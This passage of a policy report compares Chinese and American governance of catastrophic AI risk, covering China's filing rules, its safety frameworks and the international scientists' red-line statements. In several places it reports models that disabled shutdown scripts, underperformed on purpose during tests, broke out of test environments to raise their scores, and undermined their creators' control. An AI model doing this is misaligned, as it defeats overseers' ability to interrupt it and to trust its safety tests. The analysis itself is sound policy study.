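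The keyword list gives the best idea of what regulators worry about. It must contain at least 10,000 terms covering 17 of the 31 risks. Each risk in the standard's first group, content that violates "core socialist values", needs at least 200 keywords, and each risk in the second group, discrimination, needs 100. Neither group covers models that help with biological weapons or that resist their operators. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, conclude that the evaluations focus primarily on politically sensitive content. The academic article *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* likewise finds that the Measures focus particularly on the content of information.

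A few of the forbidden questions may overlap with catastrophic misuse, since the first group includes terrorism. But a model that refuses to praise an attack may still help someone plan one. The method is even less suited to loss of control, because it tests how a model answers a bank of questions rather than what the model does when it has tools, time and a goal. The filing rule also applies only to services offered to the public. A company that uses a powerful model only in-house has nothing to file, although an AI system could escape its developers' control well before release.

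### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China has a body whose leading members worry about catastrophic AI risk, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented it as the equivalent of the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had founded since 2023.

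CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations, unlike the first of those institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Singer and colleagues were most surprised to find the China Center for Information Industry Development, an arm of the industry ministry with little connection to AI, and they suggest that it may be there to represent the interests of development. In 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had been competing to become the national institute, some with websites already online, and creating a network meant the government did not have to pick one.

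The people involved in CnAISDA are more influential than the organisation itself. They include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. As of June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research team or budget. By comparison, the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Fu said CnAISDA had government support, but it was unclear which ministry had given it.

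Its boldest proposal is in a document it handed out in Paris. The English version calls on scientists and governments to agree on red lines and to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version is weaker, calling for early warnings about such systems without mentioning thresholds. Neither version specifies a number, a dangerous ability or who would act on a warning. The organization's name also differs between the languages, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

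CnAISDA does no testing of its own, whereas the British institute tests frontier models and its American counterpart has agreements to evaluate models from five companies before release. None of the three can order a company to hold a model back.

Some of CnAISDA's members test models, including for advice on making dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues say the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that in both China and the United States, different agencies hold the authority and the skill to evaluate frontier models. One recent discovery about a Chinese model came from abroad. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI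 Security Institute.

CnAISDA has had a small role within China since its launch. In July 2025 it lent its name to a new round of voluntary safety commitments by Chinese companies, which put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks than the first round had. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that DeepSeek joined the first round but not this one.

### Loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework

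The AI Safety Governance Framework contains the most detailed official writing on loss of control. TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance, has published a new version of it every September since 2024.

In the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. In 2025 they added that such a system might emerge after a sudden leap in intelligence. They also adopted a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which a commentary on the Cyberspace Administration of China's website linked to threats to human survival. Some of the framework's advice was more practical. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* cites mechanisms for returning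 to an earlier version of a model during development.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, describes actual incidents. Some models disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and some did badly on purpose once they recognised a test. Others broke out of a test environment and into real computer systems to improve their scores. The framework concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on people's ability to interrupt a model and on the value of safety tests. Its preface adds that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and that the speed and direction of this process might go beyond what people can predict or control.

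This is far more specific than anything in Xi's speeches, and its appearance in a domestic document suggests a concern that goes beyond diplomacy. However, the drafters took their examples from industry reports and mention no Chinese test with the same result. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists research institutes and companies among those who helped write it, so some of the document's warnings may reflect experts' concerns more than those of senior officials.

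Xi or his staff probably took the phrase "inherent and secondary" risks, which he used in July 2026, from the framework, where TC260 uses both terms as headings. TC260's "inherent" risks include models that deceive their testers, but also invented answers, biased algorithms, poor training data and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. Escape from human control is one of several "secondary" risks. Because *anquan* covers all of this, an official who promises to tackle inherent *anquan* risks could mean that China should make its own chips. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, used the word in another way on 13 September, the day before the release. According to The Straits Times, he called for stronger AI security because advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

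TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" and asks regulators to leave room for mistakes and let companies try new products in controlled trials. In the same opening section, it asks for research into common rules for catastrophic risk, which suggests China doesn't have such rules yet.

Carnegie stresses that the 2025 version was not binding, but thinks it could preview later standards and possibly regulations. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the 2026 version is not mandatory either, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

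Regulators have moved fastest on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In joint guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC and other agencies asked developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The agencies listed "operational loss of control" among the risks and said that users should keep the final decision. A TC260 report on agents proposes eight new standards. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* found that the report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also includes limits on agents' autonomy.

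TC260's new working group on AI safety first met on 31 March 2026. At the meeting, Zhou Bowen, who heads Shanghai AI Laboratory, asked colleagues to anticipate frontier risks. Days later TC260 published its six priorities for the year, which include agents, safety guardrails, data protection and chatbots that imitate people, according to AI Safety in China. None of the six is specifically about weapons or other catastrophic misuse.

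### AI in emergency planning

The national emergency plan already covered AI when Xi asked for an emergency response system in April 2025. That September, TC260 published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. The guidelines set out procedures and responsibilities, but AI Safety in China found only a brief reference to frontier risks in them.

A year later, in Framework 3.0, TC260 was still asking for work towards a system of laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response. Xi had made his request seventeen months earlier. An AI emergency plan would need to settle who can order a developer or data centre to shut a model down, and how quickly. Neither question has a clear public answer in China so far.

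### The missing AI law

China still has no general AI law. *AI laws and regulation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS, lists older laws and the Interim Measures among the rules that apply. The legislature amended one of those older laws, the Cybersecurity Law, in late 2025. *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (Cao, 2025) quotes the legislature's spokesman on the aim of balancing development and security. The new clause on AI supports research into basic theory and key technologies but creates no new legal requirement for companies.

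A broader law moved up the agenda in 2026. In March the head of the legislature promised only more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). By May the State Council wanted to speed up comprehensive legislation, with related work on data, computing power, algorithms and supply chains (MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) summarises the plan). It was the first official confirmation that a comprehensive law was in preparation, writes Phoebe Zhang in *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean for future of technology?*

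In August a foreign ministry official was still describing work on the law as research. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that experts had drafted their own AI laws by October, but these drafts have no legal force. A "comprehensive" law would not necessarily be strict on catastrophic risk, because the State Council's list is broad enough for a law that is mostly about data, property rights and industrial policy.

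Chinese regulators have issued binding rules on AI companion services and banned AI partners for minors, so slow procedure alone does not explain the lack of a binding rule on loss of control. Regulators may think the science is too immature for a fixed rule, which is reasonable when testing methods are changing this fast, or they may not want to slow down companies that are close to catching up with American ones. TC260's own ranking of innovation suggests that the second reason has at least some influence.

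### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has been quicker to build an international institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit that autumn. According to *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026), 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement with China shortly before Xi's Shanghai speech in July 2026. *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. The organization's headquarters will be in Shanghai.

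Chinese state media say that the organisation will promote global AI governance. Chinese officials emphasise cooperation on innovation, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). TC260 wants to use the organisation to bring countries' AI strategies, rules and technical standards closer together. None of these descriptions includes a power to inspect a developer, test a model or punish a member that ignores a danger.

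The organisation could still help with safety. Many developing countries will use Chinese open models, and few can afford to evaluate them. A shared set of tests or a channel for reporting incidents would help those governments even if no member had to act on the results. The organisation can do much less about competition to build the most advanced models, because the United States is not a member. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group sees it as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. Countries that join for training, equipment and cheap models will have little reason to press China on how it supervises its own companies.

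### What binds a Chinese frontier developer

A Chinese developer that offers a frontier model to the public must assess it, file it with the CAC and keep checking its output after launch. It must also obey the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on particular products, such as AI companions. In practice it must meet the content standard too, whatever the standard's formal status. None of these duties specifically requires the developer to find out whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen, deceive its testers or resist being switched off.

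Those questions appear in Framework 3.0, which the developer may ignore. CnAISDA's early warnings and the companies' own safety commitments are voluntary too. The guidelines on agents are harder to classify because they are not law but come partly from the regulator that reviews filings. A company that hopes for quick approval would be unwise to disregard them.

Chinese frontier companies generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. If so, they will often skip safety work that the binding rules don't require. The leadership's warnings have so far added very little to these companies' costs, because the expensive part of compliance is controlling political content, which the party would require even if it weren't worried about losing control of AI.

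The Chinese government could close much of this gap without waiting for a general AI law. Developers already test their models and report to a regulator before launch, so officials could add tests for agent behaviour and dangerous biological knowledge to the existing standard. They would need evaluators who can tell a sound test from a poor one, and a way to test models that companies use only in-house. They would also have to be willing to refuse a filing from a leading Chinese company if its model failed the new tests.

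## Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Some of China's most senior computer scientists describe the danger of AI far more bluntly than the country's leaders do. Singer and colleagues quote Andrew Yao telling the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a new species much more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Since October 2023, Yao and several dozen Chinese and Western colleagues have written five joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The statements show what these scientists want from governments, but they are much weaker evidence of what Xi and the Politburo think.

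### Organisers, money and drafting

Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yao; Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua University. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, compares such meetings to "track II" diplomacy, in which nobody officially represents a government. The separation from government is loose at IDAIS, whose signatories have included a senior official of Singapore's media development authority and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry.

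The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit, runs the dialogues. It started in 2023 as a project of the American research organisation FAR.AI and had become independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Its known funding comes from American philanthropy. Good Ventures lists two grants totalling $1,167,513 that Open Philanthropy recommended, and the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The forum says it takes no money from corporate AI labs. Chinese institutions, including the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, have co-hosted the two meetings in China.

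The participants usually begin a meeting by discussing the risks and possible remedies, then agree on a text and sign it. In Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, they then presented it to officials, executives or retired politicians. Some of the guests also sign, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, so not all the signatories are scientists. The Beijing meeting lasted only two days, and the London meeting three. When two or three dozen people have to agree on a text within days, it will probably stay close to what most of them already believed.

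### Red lines, from Ditchley Park to Beijing

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The signatories of its statement wrote that AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. The statement appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The signatories wanted governments to register models above a certain level of ability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. They also wanted red lines, with operators required to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with every copy. They called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety.

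CHAI published the text in English and Chinese, and the Chinese version is stricter on one point. In the English version, developers are asked to show "to regulators' satisfaction" that a system will not cross a red line, while in the Chinese version they must prove it to obtain the regulator's approval. At least in this case, the Chinese signatories did not reserve their strongest language for foreign readers.

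The Ditchley Park text left open where the red lines should be. In March 2024 the Beijing meeting proposed five, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

1. *Autonomous replication or improvement.* People must explicitly approve, and take part, whenever an AI system makes copies of itself or becomes more capable. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well.
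2. *Power seeking.* No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
3. *Help with weapons.* No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. *Cyberattacks.* No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
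5. *Deception.* No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

The other red lines depend on the one against deception, because a model that can hide its abilities could pass every other test. Most of the red lines forbid an ability even if a system never uses it, so in principle a tester could find a breach before release. But the terms "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" have no numerical thresholds, and the signatories said that researchers still had to turn the red lines into tests.

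To enforce the red lines, they proposed that each government register powerful models and large training runs, and that developers show their systems stayed within the lines. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. The scientists' signatures did not commit their governments to these terms, so a model reaching a red line triggers no automatic response. Two years later in London, the participants wrote that some frontier systems could already carry out attacks that once took specialists weeks, which is close to the red line on cyberattacks and may be past it.

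### Safety assurance and verification in Venice

At the Venice meeting in September 2024, participants worked on how to enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes that regulators set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, which is a detailed argument, with evidence, that the system's design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trained the model further or released it. After release, the model would be monitored continuously, and automatic checks would shut it down if someone ran it under conditions the safety case did not cover.

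The signatories asked for safety cases because they thought testing gives only a rough picture of a model. A developer that finds no dangerous behaviour may have tested for the wrong things.

If either China or the United States promised to restrain its developers, the other would need some way to check. The Venice group therefore wanted international funds for methods that let outsiders confirm a developer's test results without seeing its secrets. Later, states might use similar methods to check each other's declarations of large training runs, through audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips. The group also proposed an international body for emergencies, through which national authorities would agree on incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires" that trigger a response.

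Published copies of the statement differ on the funding target. The version Nathan Gardels printed in the magazine Noema sets an eventual target for the funds of a third of AI research and development (Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*), while the IDAIS text has only "a significant fraction". Someone evidently changed the target, though it is unclear when or why.

### Deception in Shanghai, attackers in London

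The dialogues moved to Shanghai in July 2025. Earlier statements had treated loss of control as a future danger. The Shanghai statement differed mainly in saying that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The signatories again asked for safety evaluations before release and monitoring afterwards. They also wanted red lines for behaviour that outsiders could verify, and research into systems designed to be safe from the start. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found that much of this echoed the earlier meetings, but with a greater sense of urgency.

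In April 2026, at the Royal Society in London, the group shifted its focus to criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who use AI for attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) has the full statement in Chinese and English, in which loss of control comes up only near the end, as one of the risks ahead. The signatories predicted that within a year people with very little capacity would have some of the cyberattack abilities of a state. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly, although they wrote that frontier systems already outperform PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to designing pathogens.

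The recommendations were also more practical than before. Governments and developers would agree, in a legal compact rather than a voluntary pledge, on the levels of hacking ability that trigger testing and a delayed release. Trusted defenders would get a model early so they could fix weaknesses before others found them. For biological risks, the signatories wanted mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. They also asked developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

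This agenda is easier for governments to accept. Washington and Beijing can both oppose terrorists without admitting anything about their own conduct, and the statement asks the two countries in particular to coordinate. It also leaves out attacks by states, presumably because Chinese and American participants would find that subject much harder to agree on. (The two texts differ on what is at stake. The English version has trillions of dollars and millions of lives, the Chinese one hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.)

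### Who signs for China

Four of the 19 signatories at Ditchley Park worked at Chinese institutions, as did 15 of the 32 in Shanghai. Most of them teach, do research or advise the government, and few run companies that build frontier models.

Yao has the highest scientific standing. Xi has praised his work in a public letter, and graduates of the Yao Class, the undergraduate programme Yao runs at Tsinghua, become founders and researchers at leading Chinese AI companies. Zhang Ya-Qin, who has worked in the industry, wants governments and companies to invest heavily in frontier safety research.

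Xue Lan is closer to policy. Besides advising the State Council, he chaired an expert body of the science ministry that in 2021 published ethical norms stating that AI should always remain under human control. Like Yao, he co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of control over autonomous systems. He was the lead drafter of a paper by several Chinese institutions on AI safety as a global public good, two months before the Venice statement used that phrase as its title.

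Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has spoken to the UN Security Council about possible human extinction and sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. He also directs a safety institute for the city of Beijing, which appears to test Chinese models, according to Singer and colleagues. He wrote in support of Global Call for AI Red Lines, a petition for an international agreement, that red lines require people to act on what they know.

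Some signatories disagree about open-source models. Fu Ying, the former diplomat who presented China's AI safety institute in Paris, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. In a February 2025 article, she defended open-source models against Bengio, who has warned that releasing powerful ones could lead to catastrophe. She accepted that they might be easier to misuse but argued that openness helps people find faults. The London statement, which Yao and Zhang signed, is nearer to Bengio's position. It says that delays matter most for open-weight models, because nobody can take back a release.

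A few signatories do build models. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed the red lines in Beijing. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, in Shanghai. Nobody signed for DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot at the first four meetings. (The Western side had a similar gap. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed twice, and nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind did.)

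Zhipu has the most consistent record of the Chinese developers. It was the only one among the original signatories of the safety commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Tang as founder of Z.ai, the company's newer name. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported a staged release of the company's GLM-5.3 model. If safety was the reason, that is better evidence than any of the signatures that Zhipu takes safety seriously, because a company can lose users by releasing a model more slowly.

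### Documented routes to officials

The scientists' clearest contact with officials came on the second day of the 2024 Beijing meeting, when they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and to company heads such as Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The release doesn't name the officials or mention any promise from them, and FAR.AI, as an organiser, has reason to describe the meeting as a success.

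The most senior contact on record came in July 2025, before the World AI Conference. Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has signed several of the statements, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, as he did in his public speeches, but neither official summary specifies which risks came up.

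Some participants in the dialogues are also involved in CnAISDA, the Chinese AI safety institute. At its launch in Paris, Xue introduced the institute and Yao gave the keynote, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. In Beijing the scientists had asked for "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", and in Venice for scientific consensus on risks and red lines and for early-warning thresholds. The document that CnAISDA handed out in Paris, which Singer and colleagues reprint, contains all of this in nearly the same words. In this case the scientists' ideas clearly reached an organisation with government support, although they largely run it themselves and it has no power over developers.

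The dialogues may matter more through a less visible route, their participants' roles in setting China's AI standards. Wei Kai of CAICT, who signed the statement in Shanghai, is now a vice-chair of the AI safety working group at the standards committee TC260. The group's chair is Zhou Bowen, whose Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the dialogue. AI Safety in China reports that another vice-chair comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Wei and Zhou therefore have to work with people who have quite different concerns.

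Beyond this, any influence the dialogues had on policy has to be inferred. Zhang Ya-Qin said after the Venice meeting that many governments, "including China", had used the statements to formulate policies and regulations. The press release that quotes him, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), does not identify any such policy, and Zhang is one of the dialogues' founders. Singer and colleagues suggest that CnAISDA's experts may have influenced Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025. Xi asked for early warning and emergency response, which resemble the Venice proposals, but Chinese guidelines had contained similar mechanisms since 2021.

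The timing also weakens other claims of this kind. The 2021 norms on human control came two years before the first dialogue. Zhang Jun, the ambassador whose speech MIRI quotes, asked the Security Council for a stop button three months before the group at Ditchley Park asked for rapid shutdown. Chinese experts may well have put these ideas into official texts, but they didn't need the dialogues to do it.

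### From scientists' views to leaders' views

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who attended the meeting in Beijing, told Silicon UK that he had found "remarkable agreement" on safety (*AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, 2024). Organisers should expect agreement when they invite worried people from both countries. People who think AI safety is a distraction are unlikely to attend a meeting about extreme risks, let alone sign its statement, so the agreement is weak evidence of what officials or other Chinese scientists think.

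However, the worry extends beyond the signatories. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, is on none of the lists from the first four meetings. Three months after his lecture, he warned at a conference in Shanghai that AI might come to direct its own training and develop beyond human control. Concordia AI notes that Zheng had not previously spoken in public about frontier safety. His speech makes it somewhat more likely that he told the Politburo about loss of control, although he may have formed or sharpened his view after the lecture. At the same Shanghai conference, Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

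A more serious objection is that the party may let these scientists speak because they are useful to it. University presidents in China are generally party officials, and research priorities follow national ones. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. Respected scientists who share Western fears help China do that, whether or not Xi shares them.

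That explains why the state tolerates the dialogues, but it doesn't show that the scientists are insincere. Yao gives the same warning at home, and some of what he has signed would be inconvenient for China. Delaying the release of risky open-weight models would affect Chinese companies in particular, and a government that guards its sovereignty would not welcome international audits. A state that only wanted good publicity might have preferred much vaguer texts. Still, Beijing loses nothing when a professor signs, so these demands are evidence of Yao's views rather than the government's.

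The American signatories show that scientists' signatures can be a poor guide to their government's policy. Russell, Max Tegmark of MIT and Dan Hendrycks, who advises Elon Musk's company xAI, have all signed. But in January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI within hours of taking office, and the next month Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

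Chinese academics do have better access. They are among the main channels for policy ideas in China and often advise senior party leaders. Xue and Wei hold the kind of advisory and standard-setting posts that most outside critics in Washington could not get. But Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, judges that the people who work on frontier risk have far less institutional power than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Her main evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. It lists six categories of AI risk, starting with political security, which includes the danger that a fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest. According to Lee, the foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow frontier development as "fearmongering" that same month.

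Officials' own warnings are therefore better evidence of leaders' views than anything a scientist signs, although most of those warnings also commit the speaker to little. The dialogues are more useful as a sign of which proposals are readily available to Chinese officials. Gardels compares them to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957 and helped to prepare several arms control treaties. He has a stake in the comparison because he co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting. The first of those treaties also took six years. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* offers a more modest model, a glossary of AI terms from another unofficial dialogue, which lasted through political disruption because it served both countries' domestic needs.

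This kind of influence can go unnoticed for years. Singer and colleagues expect that a major AI accident could quickly shift Chinese officials' attention from innovation back to risk. The officials would then need thresholds, tests and shutdown procedures in a hurry, and Xue, Wei and Zhou would be well placed to write the first drafts of these.

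## The American turn to winning the race, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, President Biden ordered American companies to tell the federal government about the most powerful AI models they trained. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and six months later the White House published a plan for winning a global AI race. The plan includes more safety work than its title suggests, but almost none of it is binding on AI companies.

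### What the 2023 order required

Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), runs to 36 pages and covers jobs, privacy and civil rights as well as catastrophic risk. The part on catastrophic risk concerns "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Biden had therefore put loss of control into an official definition more than two years before Xi is known to have mentioned the risk.

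The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from the developers of such models on:

- the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who held the model's weights, the parameters that anyone would need to run a copy, and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

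Until the government published guidance on such tests, the third report had to include any tests the company had run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real events, or self-replication.

Under a provisional threshold, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Real training is slower, but the model and cluster thresholds would have covered many of the same companies.

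These duties were modest. On a strict reading, companies had to report the tests they ran but did not have to run any particular test. The reporting section did not allow the government to stop a release. China's filing rules for chatbots give officials more power over a launch.

The legal basis was also fragile. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. He relied on emergency economic powers for a second set of rules, which would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers training large models. Congress had not voted for either set of duties, so the next president could end them without its approval.

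Biden, too, wanted America to lead, and his order refers to making the companies and technologies of the future "in America". But he also told officials to promote safety principles with other countries, "including our competitors", and that part of American policy changed most.

### Revocation, Paris and a new name

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 through an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The AI order was item (ggg) on the list of rescissions, according to a note in the federal code published by Counsel Stack. Trump revoked many other Biden policies at the same time, which suggests that undoing his predecessor's work was part of the motive.

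A second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), followed three days later. It set a national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write a plan for doing so. Officials also had to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. If those changes couldn't be made immediately, agencies were to grant all available exemptions until they were. The order has no provision on risk, and it uses the word "safe" only when citing the title of the Biden order.

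Dropping the reporting duty fits the definition of corner-cutting fairly well, because the government departed from an existing baseline partly for the sake of speed. The new order cites "clearing a path for the United States to act decisively" to keep its lead, but it also cites ideological bias in AI systems. It is harder to say how much safety the country lost. The government gave up a legal right to information about models in training, but it had never had the power to block one.

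Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. He told the audience he had not come to talk about AI safety, which he said had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier, a reference to Bletchley. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he proposed building power plants and chip factories instead of "hand-wringing about safety". VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI* also quotes him as saying that overregulation could stop a new industrial revolution by deterring innovators from taking necessary risks.

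Leaders often sound more worried about AI at summits than in front of voters. Vance, speaking at the successor to a safety summit, sounded less worried than almost any other speaker could have. He risked little by giving the speech, but it was unusually consistent with his government's policy at home.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which had tested frontier models under Biden, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Although the new name dropped "safety", the office continued testing models, and a month later the White House gave it a long list of new tasks.

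### The Action Plan's reasons for racing

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July under the heading "Winning the Race", opens by stating that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The introduction's signatories were Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" in the White House's press release, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

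The main reason the introduction gives for racing is that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. It also says AI will bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, with new drugs, materials and media, and scholars reading ancient scrolls once thought unreadable.

According to the plan, America and its allies must win this race just as "we won the space race". The space race is an odd model for the contest the plan describes. The Moon landing was a single event that everyone could recognise, but having the largest AI ecosystem depends on market share, which a country can gain one year and lose the next. The plan therefore gives no point at which the United States would have won and could slow down.

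The plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence either. It calls for America to have the most powerful AI systems, but most of its recommendations concern energy, skills, factories, exports and the use of AI in government and business. China's AI+ Initiative also leaves out AGI. Both governments have published plans to compete over industry and influence rather than to build superintelligence first.

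The recommendations come under three "pillars". The first, on innovation, has 15 headings, from removing "red tape" to adopting AI in the armed forces. The second, on infrastructure, has eight and deals with data centres, the electricity grid, chip factories and cybersecurity. The third, on diplomacy and security, has seven, including exporting American AI to allies, tightening controls on chips and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Biden had wanted to talk to competitors about safety, whereas the new plan treats international discussions mainly as another place to compete with China.

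The White House also encourages open-weight models, because they could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value", but it leaves the decision to release one entirely to the developer. Xi promotes open models for much the same reason. Neither government has said what it would do if a dangerous model were released and could not be withdrawn.

### What the plan would remove and what it would add

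The plan contains roughly 100 recommended actions. Those that bear most directly on rules and safety are as follows.

| Subject | Actions | What they involve |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or discouraging AI rules | 5 | Asking the public which federal rules hinder AI; revising or repealing such rules; considering a state's AI laws when awarding federal money; checking whether state laws interfere with the communications regulator; reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's AI cases |
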